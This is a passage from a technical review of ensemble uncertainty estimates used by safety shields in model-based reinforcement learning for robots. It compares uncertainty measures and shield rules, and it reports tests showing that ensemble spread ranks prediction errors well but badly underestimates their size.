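- In expectation propagation, a single rollout follows the average prediction.
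- In moment matching, a single bell curve with the same mean and variance replaces the cloud of particles at every step.

The choice can greatly change the estimated risk. Suppose a robot stands 1 metre from a wall and anything closer than 0.8 metres is a violation. One of the five members predicts that the robot drifts 3 cm towards the wall at each step, and the other four predict no drift. The prediction covers ten steps and leaves out random noise.

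If each particle keeps the same member throughout, a fifth of the particles drift to 0.7 metres, and the estimated risk is 20%. If each particle draws a new member at every step, a violation requires drawing the drifting member in at least seven of the ten steps, and the estimate falls to about 0.09%. If every step follows the members' average prediction, the robot ends at 0.94 metres and no violation appears.

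Keeping the same ensemble member throughout a rollout makes the most sense for a shield. The robot either drifts or it doesn't, and the uncertainty is about which member is right. Redrawing the member at every step turns this uncertainty into independent noise, which tends to cancel out and can make the shield underestimate the risk. Redrawing can also overestimate it. With a drift of 10 cm per step, drawing the member that predicts drift three times is enough for a violation, so redrawing gives a violation probability of 32%, compared with 20% for keeping the member.

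Keeping the member also lets the shield separate the two kinds of uncertainty at any future step. For the particles' state $s$, grouped by member $b$,

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_b\big[\mathrm{Var}(s \mid b)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_b\big(\mathbb{E}[s \mid b]\big)}_{\text{epistemic}} \;=\; \text{total variance}.$$

The first term is the average scatter among particles that follow the same member, and the second is the scatter between the members' averages. Twenty particles are too few for a shield with five members, because each average then comes from only four particles, and even identical members would appear to disagree slightly.

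Chua and colleagues found that the choice of scheme affected performance only slightly on their four control tasks, and that the type of model mattered more. But they measured reward, which depends mostly on typical outcomes, while a shield depends on rare ones.

Li and colleagues average the members' predictions at each step and feed the average back to all five heads. The spread then measures disagreement about the next step from a shared state, so it does not accumulate. In the 3 cm example, the standard deviation between members would be 1.2 cm at step 1 and still 1.2 cm at step 10. If each member followed its own predictions, the standard deviation would reach 12 cm by step 10.

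### Four measures in three states

The measures are easiest to compare on a single step. Five ensemble members each predict a robot's distance from a wall after its next action. Each prediction is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, and a distance below 0.8 metres is a violation. In the third state, the members agree, but the true distance will be 0.5 metres.

| | Familiar state | Unfamiliar state | Shared error |
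|---|---|---|---|
| Members' means | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.4, 0.9, 1.3, 1.6, 0.8 | 1.2 for all five |
| Average prediction | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Variance of the means | 0.004 | 0.172 | 0 |
| Largest predicted variance | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Jensen–Rényi divergence | 0.17 | 1.29 | 0 |
| Aleatoric share of total variance | 0.71 | 0.05 | 1 |

The familiar and unfamiliar states have the same average prediction. A shield that used only that average and the predicted noise would estimate a 2.3% risk in both.

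**Variance of the means.** The most common measure is

$$\hat{\Sigma} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\mu_k - \bar{\mu})^2,$$

where $K$ is the number of members, $\mu_k$ is the mean predicted by member $k$ and $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means. Li and colleagues define their uncertainty this way, although Singh found that their released code takes the square root. The difference matters when a designer multiplies the result by a penalty. The variance is 43 times larger in the unfamiliar state than in the familiar one, but the standard deviation is less than seven times larger.

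The variance of the members' mean predictions rises with noise as well as with lack of data. In an idealised case where each network predicts the average of $n$ nearby observations, each with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the variance across members is about $\sigma^2/n$. It is therefore the same, 0.01, in a noisy place with $\sigma = 1$ and 100 observations as in a quiet place with $\sigma = 0.2$ and only four.

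**Largest predicted variance.** Another option ignores disagreement and takes the largest noise that any member predicts,

$$\max_k \lVert \Sigma_k \rVert_F,$$

where the Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Offline methods such as MOPO, which learn from a fixed log, use it to penalise risky predictions. It is 0.01 in all three states above, so it detects nothing. It works only if at least one member happens to predict more noise in unfamiliar places.

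**Jensen–Rényi divergence.** Seo and colleagues use this measure in their filter, UNISafe. It pools the members' bell curves into one mixture, measures how spread out the mixture is, and subtracts the average spread of the individual curves. What remains comes from the differences between members. For one version of the measure, based on quadratic Rényi entropy, a simple formula exists:

$$\mathrm{JRD} = -\log\Big[\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i,j} D_{ij}\Big] + \frac{1}{K}\sum_i \log D_{ii},$$

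$$D_{ij} = |\Sigma_i+\Sigma_j|^{-1/2}\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12(\mu_i-\mu_j)^{\top}(\Sigma_i+\Sigma_j)^{-1}(\mu_i-\mu_j)\Big).$$

Each $D_{ij}$ measures how much two members' curves overlap. The formula divides the distance between means by the predicted noise, so a 10 cm gap counts for little if both members predict 30 cm of noise.

The result cannot exceed $\log K$, which is 1.61 for five members. The unfamiliar state scores 1.29, and members that disagreed by a hundred metres would score no more than 1.61. With many dimensions, even small disagreements bring the result close to the limit. If two members' means differ by only a tenth of a standard deviation in each of 1,000 latent dimensions, the overlap term falls to about 8% of its maximum. The quadratic version can also turn slightly negative when members agree on the mean but predict very different amounts of noise. For example, two members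 with the same mean and variances of 0.01 and 1 score about −0.09.

**Share of aleatoric variance.** Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, compare the noise with the total variance. Their method, UPSi, uses

$$\bar{\Sigma} = \Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \Sigma_k^{-1}\Big)^{-1}, \qquad G = \bar{\Sigma}\,(\bar{\Sigma}+\hat{\Sigma})^{-1}.$$

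They call $G$ a Kalman gain, after the Kalman filter, an algorithm that weighs a prediction against a measurement by how uncertain each is. When the state has several dimensions, they average the gain over them. The gain is close to 1 when the members agree to within the noise, and close to 0 when their disagreement is much larger than the noise.

In the idealised network above, the gain is $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\sigma^2/n) = n/(n+1)$. The noise cancels, so the gain depends only on the number of observations $n$. It is 0.99 in the noisy place with 100 observations and 0.8 in the quiet place with four.

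High predicted noise can also mask disagreement between the members. If the members in the unfamiliar state predicted a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 0.1, the gain would rise from 0.05 to 0.59, although their means would be just as far apart. In a nearly noiseless system, even a small disagreement gives a low gain. For example, a disagreement of 3 millimetres against 1 millimetre of noise gives a gain of 0.1. Averaging over dimensions can also hide a low gain in one of them. If 19 of 20 dimensions have a gain of 0.99 and the distance to the wall has a gain of 0.05, the average is 0.94.

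UPSi also weights the members' means by their stated precision when it averages them, and measures $\hat\Sigma$ around that weighted average. A confident member therefore pulls the combined prediction towards its own. If the member that predicts 1.6 metres in the unfamiliar state had a standard deviation of 0.02, the combined prediction would move from 1.0 to about 1.5 metres. But the gain would fall to 0.004, so the state would still count as uncertain.

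Seo and colleagues compared three of these measures in a simulated task where a robot arm pulls the middle block from a stack, setting each threshold by the same procedure. Without a filter, the task failed in 41% of 1,000 trials. The variance of the means gave the lowest failure rate, 18%, but the robot ran out of time in 28% of trials. Jensen–Rényi divergence gave 20% failures and 8% timeouts, and the largest predicted variance gave 25% failures and 11% timeouts. The main advantage of Jensen–Rényi divergence was that the robot finished the task more often.

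### What a shield can do with the numbers

The table below applies four rules to the three states, with a tolerated risk of $\Delta = 0.05$. The margin rule subtracts 1.64 total standard deviations from the average prediction and requires the result to be at least 0.8. For a bell curve, the chance of a value below that result is 5%. The limit of 0.5 on the gain is an arbitrary choice for illustration.

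| Rule | Familiar state | Unfamiliar state | Shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk over members | 4.6%, allow | 33%, block | 0.003%, allow |
| Worst member's risk | 16%, block | almost 100%, block | 0.003%, allow |
| Margin that grows with spread | 0.805, allow | 0.30, block | 1.04, allow |
| Hard limit on spread | 0.71, allow | 0.05, block | 1, allow |

Every rule allows the action in the shared-error state because the ensemble members all predict that it is safe, and the robot ends up 30 cm inside the forbidden zone.

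**Average risk** is the fraction of rollouts that are unsafe when a shield pools them from all the members. It is easy to compute but hard to interpret. In the unfamiliar state, nearly every attempt would end in a violation if the member that predicts 0.4 metres is right, and none would if the member that predicts 1.6 metres is right, so an average risk of 33% does not mean that a third of attempts would end in one.

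The average also depends on ensemble size. If one member is certain of a crash and the rest are certain of safety, the average crash probability is 20% with five members but 4% with 25, which is low enough to pass the shield.

**Worst-member rules** apply the safety test to every ensemble member separately. In *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification*, Gronauer, Haider and colleagues (2024) plan a sequence of actions and compute a tube for each member, a region around the planned path that should contain the real path despite the noise. Every tube must stay inside the safe region and end in a set of states from which a backup controller can keep the system safe. The filter picks the plan whose first action is closest to the agent's proposed action. If no plan passes the test for every member, the filter continues with the last plan that did. The method broke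 the safety rules far less often than the reinforcement-learning methods it was compared with, and adding a rough hand-written model of the system reduced violations to zero.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters* (2022) sets out the principle behind such rules. If engineers know only a set of plausible models, the filter should assume the least favourable one. The resulting guarantee holds only if the true dynamics are in the set, and training five networks doesn't ensure that. Each added member can also make the rule stricter, because it can raise the worst risk but never lower it. In the familiar state, the rule blocks the action because one member has a mean of 0.9.

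It also needs more computation. Splitting 512 rollouts among five members leaves about 102 each. Even if all 102 are safe, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the member's own risk is below about 3%.

**Majority voting** is less strict. *Learning Ensembles of Vision-based Safety Control Filters* (Tabbara and Sibai, 2024) compared averaging, majority voting and a consensus rule, in which a third, more accurate model decides only when two others disagree. The ensemble members are safety filters rather than dynamics models, and they differ in training method and pretrained vision network, not only in random weights. On simulated driving accidents, these varied ensembles classified states and actions more accurately than individual models.

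Voting still ignores the size of each member's predicted risk, which matters to a shield. In the unfamiliar state, three of the five members predict a risk above the 5% limit, so the majority blocks the action. If the member with a mean of 0.9 had predicted 1.0 instead, its risk would fall to 2.3% and the vote would allow the action, although another member would still predict a violation with certainty.

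Margins that grow with spread are a computationally simple substitute for averaging. The rule in the table treats the pooled predictions as one bell curve and gives risks similar to those from averaging, at 4.5% for the familiar state and 32% for the unfamiliar one. Its advantage is that designers can set separate multipliers for noise and disagreement. The familiar state passes by only 5 millimetres, and the shield would block it with a multiplier of 2 instead of 1.64.

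**Hard limits** on spread, unlike the other rules, can block an action even when no member predicts danger. Suppose the members predict distances of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8 metres. The predicted risk is practically zero for every member, so the average, worst-member and voting rules all allow the action. The gain is about 0.003, so a hard limit blocks it. Blocking makes sense if members that disagree this much may all be wrong, but it also stops the agent from visiting and learning about places that are probably harmless.

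A hard limit on disagreement also needs a risk rule, because the ensemble members can agree that an action is dangerous. UPSi and UNISafe both combine the two. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* describes a self-driving car that predicts pedestrians' movements with an ensemble and switches to a cautious fallback when the predictions differ too much. The method measures this spread with the largest singular value, which reflects the direction in which the members disagree most, so a large disagreement in one dimension isn't averaged away.

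Some methods put the spread into the agent's objective instead of using a shield. Li and colleagues subtract $\lambda$ times the spread from the reward while training a policy in imagined rollouts. With $\lambda$ at or below 0.5, the policy scored well in those rollouts but often collided or failed to walk in the real dynamics. With $\lambda$ at 2 or above, it learned little beyond staying in well-known states.

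A penalty trades uncertainty against reward, so a large enough reward can outweigh it. *Learning from World Feedback* reports that penalties on dynamics uncertainty even raised a planner's collision rate, from 26% to 34%. One possible reason is that the route with the lowest model uncertainty is not always the one furthest from obstacles.

*Mind the Uncertainty* (Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues, 2023) adds probabilistic safety constraints to ensemble rollouts, using optimistic estimates for epistemic uncertainty and pessimistic ones for noise. The optimism makes the agent explore what it doesn't know, which is useful for learning, whereas a hard limit on epistemic uncertainty would prevent that exploration.

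### One network instead of several

Running five networks takes about five times as much computation as running one. Evidential deep learning is designed to estimate both kinds of uncertainty with a single network in one pass. *Uncertainty-Driven Replay Memory for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses this advantage over ensembles.

Instead of one bell curve, an evidential network outputs a distribution over possible bell curves. For continuous quantities this is usually a Normal-Inverse-Gamma distribution, which *Overcoming Non-stationary Dynamics with Evidential Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) takes from earlier work by Amini and colleagues. It has four parameters. The best guess of the mean is $\gamma$, the amount of evidence behind that guess is $\nu$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe the noise. The two uncertainties are then

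$$\text{aleatoric} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha-1}, \qquad \text{epistemic} = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}.$$

The aleatoric share of the total is $\nu/(\nu+1)$, which has the same form as the gain of the idealised averaging network, so $\nu$ acts as a virtual number of observations. To match the example, an evidential network would need to output $\nu = 2.5$ in the familiar state and about 0.06 in the unfamiliar one.

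But the network never counts its observations, so it has to learn $\nu$ from outcomes, and the outcomes don't determine it. After averaging over all the possible bell curves, the predicted distribution depends on $\nu$ and $\beta$ only through the combination $\beta(1+\nu)/\nu$. With $\alpha = 2$, the settings $\nu = 1, \beta = 1$ and $\nu = 0.1, \beta = 0.18$ predict practically the same outcomes. The first setting divides the variance equally between noise and ignorance, while the second attributes ten times as much to ignorance as to noise. More data can't distinguish between them, so the split depends on the extra penalty the designers add to the training loss.

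Published criticism supports this. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, found that the epistemic uncertainty these networks learn is unreliable and does not vanish even with unlimited data. They conclude that when evidential methods do well in practice, it is despite poor uncertainty estimates. Adding uncertainty about the model itself helps, but takes more computation, which using a single network was meant to save.

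*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) offers an explanation for the good results. Tasks such as detecting unusual inputs test ranking but not scale, because unusual inputs only need to score higher than ordinary ones. A shield with a hard limit could work with good ranking alone if its designers set the limit from data, but a shield that adds the epistemic variance to a safety margin also needs the right scale.

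*Evidential Latent World Models for Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this approach to latent world models. Its method, MUARL, adds evidential outputs to TD-MPC2, an agent that plans in a learned latent space. The planner samples many action sequences and favours the best ones. It penalises predicted safety costs and model uncertainty, and adjusts the weight of each penalty automatically.

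In a simulated navigation task with a small car, the evidential uncertainty detected out-of-distribution states much better than stochastic ensembles and normalizing flows (networks that estimate how likely an input is under the training data). On the Safety Gymnasium navigation tasks, MUARL met the safety limit more often and had lower total costs than model-free agents and other model-based methods. Its task performance was competitive, and it required modest extra computation.

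The detection result measures ranking, so it doesn't conflict with the criticism by Shen and colleagues. The lower costs come from the whole planner, which also penalises predicted safety costs directly, so they don't show that the uncertainty has the right scale. MUARL also has no component that vetoes individual actions. Its penalties lower the scores of unsafe or uncertain plans, but the planner can still choose one if its predicted reward is high enough.

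## How well ensemble spread matches real prediction error

A shield that sets a hard limit on ensemble spread needs the spread to be larger where the prediction error is larger. A shield that calculates a safety margin from the spread also needs it to match the size of the error. Researchers can test both properties most directly on models of measured states, such as joint angles and speeds, because they can compare each prediction with the measured outcome. In these tests, spread has mostly ranked errors well, but in the most detailed test its scale was wrong by more than a factor of ten.

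### Ranking errors in simulated robots

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2022) made an early comparison of the uncertainty penalties used in offline reinforcement learning. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, they trained ensembles on logs from simulated robots and measured how well six uncertainty measures tracked the squared error of the predicted next state.

They ran two tests. The first scored the ensembles on logs recorded by other policies. For the second, harder test, they trained policies inside the learned model without any penalty, so the policies could exploit its errors, and kept the five whose predicted reward exceeded their real reward the most. They then replayed the states and actions from those policies' rollouts in the true simulator to find the model's actual errors. The table gives the Spearman correlation between three of the measures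 and the error, on a two-legged runner (HalfCheetah) and a one-legged jumper (Hopper).

| Measure | HalfCheetah, other logs | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other logs | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Largest predicted noise | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| One member against the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

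The ensemble standard deviation, which here combines disagreement with predicted noise, was the best or nearly the best measure for ranking errors throughout. On HalfCheetah, its correlation with the errors fell from 0.82 to 0.61 when the policies had learned to exploit the model. That test is more relevant to shields, because training behind a shield also pushes an agent toward rewarding actions that the model wrongly permits.

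Ensemble spread can rank errors well and still be poor at detecting rare, large ones. Lu and colleagues tested how well the ensemble standard deviation detected the worst 1% of errors. A randomly chosen prediction from that 1% had a larger standard deviation than a randomly chosen ordinary one about 93% of the time. But the average precision was only 0.25, so roughly three out of four flagged predictions were not among the worst, averaged over possible limits on the standard deviation. A shield with such a limit would block several harmless actions for every bad prediction it caught.

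These experiments left the question of scale open, since a correlation does not depend on it.

### The Robotic World Model test

Li and colleagues reported that the spread of their ensemble "closely follows the trend of the prediction error" on ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. They supported this with plots of rollouts. Singh tested the claim quantitatively on the Robotic World Model code and trained model that Li and colleagues had released. Singh also rebuilt the model from the papers and checked that its losses and gradients exactly matched those of the released code, to rule out a faulty copy as the cause of any later difference.

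The data are ten 20-second recordings of the robot walking, with 50 steps per second and 45 measured quantities per step. Singh cut them into 20 non-overlapping trajectories of 400 steps. For each trajectory, the model receives the first 32 recorded steps and predicts the rest from its own earlier predictions and the robot's recorded actions. Singh focused mainly on the first 100 predicted steps, or two seconds, because Li and colleagues train policies on rollouts of that length.

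The spread ranked errors very well, with a Spearman correlation of +0.90 between spread and error over the first 100 steps. Part of that correlation could be trivial, because errors grow during a rollout and a simple step counter would also rank late steps above early ones. Singh therefore compared the spread with a counter, and the spread ranked errors better at every horizon from eight steps on. On 70 shorter stretches of data, the spread also ranked errors better than the size of the model's predicted change, another signal that needs no ensemble. The test that Singh had specified in advance for this second comparison, which used whole trajectories, was inconclusive.

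The spread was far too small. If it is treated as one standard deviation, 68% of errors should fall within it, but only 16% did one step ahead and 4.6% over the first 100 steps. To reach 68%, Singh would have had to multiply the spread by 6.6 at one step, by 31 over 100 steps and by 42 over 368 steps.

Li and colleagues multiply their spread by a penalty weight and do not claim that the spread gives a calibrated interval. A single weight can compensate for a constant error in scale, but not for one that grows from 6.6 to 42 as the rollout gets longer.

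### Three reasons the spread is too small

**Errors exceed the spread from the start.** When predicting one step ahead, the model works from recorded data, so no error has accumulated, yet its squared error was 174 times what the spread implied. Part of this gap could come from noise in the recordings, and part may come from model inadequacy, the error that remains because the network cannot represent the real dynamics with any weights. Disagreement among ensemble members measures at most the uncertainty about the weights, so it includes neither source of error.

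The members of the released model's ensemble share a trunk that holds 89% of each member's parameters. Singh trained two ensembles of five from scratch, one with a shared trunk and one with separate networks, and tested them on four trajectories from recordings that neither had trained on. For one-step predictions, the squared error was 7.6 times what the spread implied with a shared trunk and 2.6 times with separate networks. Over 100 steps on 20 held-out trajectories, the spread was 1.8 times closer to the error with separate networks. The ensemble of separate networks also had 3.5 times as many parameters, so sharing may not explain the whole difference.

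The released code feeds the average prediction back to every head, so the spread at step 100 covers only one step, while the error has accumulated since step 1. When Singh let each head continue from its own predictions, coverage over 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%, still less than half of the nominal 68%. This closed about three-quarters of the gap between spread and error on a logarithmic scale; for example, an error 16 times the spread would fall to twice the spread. With separate networks that each followed their own predictions, coverage was 60% on the four trajectories and 48% on the 20, where Singh used ensembles of three.

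### The collapsed noise estimate

Each head also predicts a variance, which should represent the randomness of the environment. One step ahead, the predicted standard deviation was 1,827 times smaller than the error. Li and colleagues took the low values as a sign that the environment has little randomness, but Singh traced them to the training loss. The code draws a sample from the predicted bell curve and penalises its squared distance from the observed value $y$. On average, that penalty equals

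$$(\mu - y)^2 + \sigma^2,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the predicted mean and standard deviation. Any positive $\sigma$ adds to the loss, so training pushes $\sigma$ towards zero however noisy the data are. The loss that Chua and colleagues use does not have this fault.

Singh confirmed the explanation on artificial data with known noise. Under the released loss, the predicted noise was 22 times too small and did not track changes in the true noise. Under a standard likelihood loss, which the released code contains but does not use, the predicted noise was 98% of the true level.

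Li and colleagues penalise only the disagreement between members, so the collapse does not affect their penalty, but it would ruin a shield that compares disagreement with noise, as UPSi does. From Singh's figures, the spread at one step is about 220 times the predicted noise, which gives a gain of around 0.00002. A shield that required a gain of at least 0.5 would block practically every action. The fault does not seem widespread, as Singh inspected 13 public repositories and found one with an option to train this way.

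### How far the result reaches

Singh tested one robot with one gait on flat ground, using a single dataset about 0.13% the size of the one Li and colleagues trained on. Singh did not train a policy, so the test does not show how much the wrong scale lowers reward or increases falls. The released files do not record which data the released model was trained on, so its training data may have included all ten recordings. In Singh's own models, testing on training data made the spread look better at 100 steps than it was. All the recordings also show ordinary walking, so the correlation of +0.90 is weak evidence of how the spread behaves near hazards the robot has never encountered.

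The split between ranking errors and matching their size also appears in a different kind of model. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict air pressure and friction on the surfaces of cars, as a fast substitute for simulation. Three uncertainty methods, including an ensemble of five networks, generally gave higher uncertainty to the places with larger errors. For new cars of the same body style, the uncertainty intervals contained the true values about as often as intended after the researchers rescaled them on held-out designs. The simulations contain no randomness, so any error beyond the members' disagreement comes from the networks themselves.

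### What the wrong scale does to a shield

Suppose that errors follow a bell curve centred on zero and that a shield uses the ensemble spread as its standard deviation. If the real standard deviation is $k$ times the stated one, coverage of 4.6% means

$$2\,\Phi(1/k) - 1 = 0.046, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k \approx 17,$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below $x$. Consider a hazard three stated deviations away from the predicted position. The shield computes a risk of $1-\Phi(3)$, or 0.13%. The real distance is only $3/17$ of a standard deviation, and the real risk is about 43%. In centimetres, the shield assumes a typical error of 1 cm and accepts a gap of 3 cm, although the typical error is 17 cm.

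The table repeats the calculation for other distances, and for the 33% coverage that Singh measured when each member followed its own predictions.

| Distance to hazard (stated deviations) | Stated risk | Real risk at 33% coverage | Real risk at 4.6% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 5% | 24% | 46% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 10% | 43% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 1.7% | 39% |

At 4.6% coverage, the stated risk is almost useless as an estimate of the real risk. A shield that tolerated 5% risk would have to stay about 28 stated standard deviations from the hazard, instead of the 1.64 its own calculation requires.

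The calculated risk assumes that errors follow a centred bell curve, but the errors Singh measured do not. If they did, a multiplier of 17 would restore 68% coverage over 100 steps. The data required 31, which would put the real risk at three stated deviations near 46%. Large errors were also more frequent than a bell curve predicts. Even after rescaling, only 84% of errors fell within two standard deviations, instead of 95%. The assumption also limits the calculated risk to 50%, because a centred error is as likely to carry the robot away from the hazard as towards it. If a model consistently underestimates braking distance, its errors all point towards the wall and a crash can be close to certain.

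An ensemble that ranks errors well can still rank risks badly, because the multiplier needed to correct its spread changes with the horizon. Suppose one hazard is three predicted standard deviations away at the next step and another is five away at step 100. The shield assigns a much higher risk to the first. With Singh's multipliers of 6.6 for the next step and 31 for step 100, the real risks are about 32% and 44%, so the second hazard is riskier.

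### A more favourable case

Other researchers report that ensemble disagreement reliably indicates where a model is accurate. In *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent can trust a learned model inside the certain set, the states and actions whose epistemic uncertainty is below a limit. They base this on several experiments by their own group.

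The most direct evidence comes from *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues, 2024), which tests an ensemble on a simulated pendulum. The pendulum's dynamics are known exactly, so the researchers could calculate the ensemble's prediction error at every angle and speed. They trained the ensemble on data that traced a spiral through these states, then mapped the prediction error and the disagreement between members. Disagreement was low in the same regions where error was low, and both grew with distance from the data. The paper compares the two maps visually, without a correlation coefficient, and a pendulum has only two state variables.

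The same paper introduced MACURA, an algorithm that trains an agent on rollouts from the ensemble and stops each rollout when disagreement exceeds a limit. On most of the simulated robots, MACURA learned faster than earlier methods that train on model rollouts. Training became unstable when the researchers replaced their uncertainty measure with one that compares a single member against the rest. Lu and colleagues had found almost no rank correlation for a measure of that type, so we would expect this instability if MACURA depends on good ranking.

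*On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025) extended this to longer rollouts with Infoprop, a method that estimates how much of each prediction is due to disagreement, removes that part, and stops when too much uncertainty has built up. On the simulated Hopper, rollouts of up to 100 steps stayed close to the real distribution of states, while an earlier method's 11-step rollouts spread much too widely. The published comparison shows one of the robot's state variables.

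The group also used Infoprop on the Mini Wheelbot, a small physical unicycle robot that falls over unless its motors constantly correct it. After 11 minutes of real driving data, the learned policy raced substantially better than a conventional controller that plans with a model. Two safety filters, UPSi and the one in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), rely on the same certain set. The second is trained to avoid both failures and uncertain states.

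### Why both findings can hold

The experiments of Frauenknecht and colleagues mostly test how well ensemble disagreement ranks predictions by their error. MACURA stops a rollout when disagreement exceeds a limit, which it sets by finding the value that 95% of first-step predictions stay below and multiplying it by a tuning factor. If every disagreement value were 17 times too small, the limit would be too, and the same rollouts would stop at the same steps. An ensemble whose disagreement has the wrong scale can therefore still work well in MACURA.

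Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, obtained a similar result with the kind of shared-trunk ensemble that Singh tested, on the same type of robot but with about 6 million simulated transitions. During training, they stopped each rollout once the ensemble's disagreement exceeded a limit, which they had set from its disagreement after a warm-up phase. Compared with fixed 32-step rollouts, this reduced rollout computation by 72% and the error over 160 steps from 0.429 to 0.389. Fixed 8-step rollouts reduced computation by 66% but increased the error to 0.458. The disagreement was useful because it indicated when longer rollouts had become worthwhile, which again requires only relative values.

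Frauenknecht and colleagues also build their ensemble differently, training separate networks with a likelihood loss, which avoids both the shared trunk and the collapsed noise estimate. On a simple random walk, the usual way of sampling rollouts from such an ensemble overestimated the randomness, the opposite of the fault Singh found. So an ensemble can be overconfident or underconfident depending on how its designers build it and sample rollouts from it.

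The scale of the predicted uncertainty matters again when a shield has to calculate a risk. UPSi computes reachable sets that are meant to contain every state the system could be in. These sets assume that, inside the certain set, the ensemble's predicted noise is at least as large as the real noise and its average prediction is unbiased. According to Frauenknecht and colleagues, suitable initial variances can enforce the first assumption, and the second typically holds if the networks have enough capacity. Singh's measurements show how both can fail. The released model's predicted noise had collapsed, and its errors were far larger than its members' disagreement even one step ahead. Limiting the shield to states of low disagreement would not reveal either problem.

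### Why members agree on wrong answers

The prediction of member $k$ is the sum of three parts,

$$\text{prediction}_k = \text{truth} + b + v_k,$$

where $b$ is an error that all members share and $v_k$ is the part specific to that member. When we compare two members, $b$ cancels, so spread can only estimate the size of $v_k$. In Singh's one-step test, the spread accounted for about 0.6% of the released model's squared error, or 1 part in 174. For the ensemble of separate networks the figure was about 38%. Noise in the data and errors that the members shared made up the rest.

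Adding members makes the spread less erratic but does not remove $b$. If five members differ by independent bell-curve errors, the computed spread will by chance be less than half of its true value about 13% of the time. With 20 members, this happens less than once in a thousand cases. Beyond that, Lu and colleagues found no consistent benefit from larger ensembles. The best ensemble size depended on the robot, the data and the uncertainty measure.

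Ensemble members share errors because they learn from the same data and because their shared architecture makes them generalise in the same way. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, studied networks that make predictions for points on a graph, such as sensors on a road network, by repeatedly combining each point's information with that of its neighbours. Across eight datasets, independently trained members gave almost the same predictions, and ensembles of ten did no better than ensembles of five. Averaging the members' weights into one network generally worsened performance, so the members had learned nearly the same function with different weights.

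On a dataset of traffic speeds, the ensemble gave the true speeds only about a third as much probability density as a baseline that predicts the same bell curve everywhere. A Gaussian process on the same road network did much better, and its uncertainty rose with distance from the sensors in the training data.

Vieira and colleagues link this to smoothing. Every member fits the training points, so the members differ very little there. If the architecture also forces predictions to change gradually between points, the differences must grow gradually too, so they stay small near training points. They prove a bound on the total disagreement that depends on how smooth the predictions are and how well the graph connects the other points to the training points. The bound holds whether or not the predictions are correct.

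The result shows that low disagreement can come from the architecture alone, and a shield would treat that agreement as evidence that the model has learned the dynamics. However, most dynamics models of measured states are not graph networks, and in the researchers' own illustration, an ensemble of plain neural networks did disagree between training points.

Lu and colleagues also found that ensembles of dynamics models detected large prediction errors better than they detected distance from the training data. A case among the 10% with the largest errors had a 90% chance of getting a larger spread than a case from the rest. For the 10% farthest from the training data, the chance was 79%. Spread can be low far from the data because the models generalise correctly, in which case the agent can safely use them there. It can also be low because of feature collapse, in which a network maps very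 different inputs to nearly the same internal values.

Improving an ensemble's networks can make its spread a less reliable measure of uncertainty. *Entropy-regularized Gradient Estimators for Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2025) notes that members become less diverse as networks get larger, and that ensembles measure uncertainty less effectively as their members predict more accurately. *Uncertainty Estimation using Variance-Gated Distributions* (2025) reports that diversity also collapses during training. A designer who enlarges a dynamics model or trains it for longer should therefore test the spread against real prediction error again.

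### Making the members differ

Fully separate networks remain the usual recommendation. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) concludes that full deep ensembles and their extensions still set the standard for uncertainty quality. Designs that vary only the last layer take less computation and recover much of the benefit, but they miss the differences between networks that converge to different solutions. The shared-trunk design of Li and colleagues has the same limitation. It is still an open question whether a few separate networks with several heads each would do nearly as well with less computation.

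Randomised prior functions take a more deliberate approach. *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling* (2025) describes an ensemble of 100 small networks in which member $m$ has the form

$$f_m(x) = g_m(x) + \alpha\, p_m(x).$$

Training updates $g_m$ but leaves $p_m$ at its random initial weights, and $\alpha$ sets how much $p_m$ contributes. Where there are data, training adjusts $g_m$ to cancel out $p_m$, so the members agree. Elsewhere training doesn't force this cancellation, so the random networks can make the members' predictions differ.

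Suppose two ensemble members are trained to predict that a car needs 2 metres to brake on a dry road. Their random parts contribute +0.3 and −0.2 metres there, so their trained parts learn to output 1.7 and 2.2. On ice, which is missing from the training data, the random parts contribute +0.1 and +0.4. If the trained parts stay the same, the members predict 1.8 and 2.6 metres. The shield can treat this 0.8-metre disagreement as a sign that it lacks data on ice, even though both members were trained on the same log.

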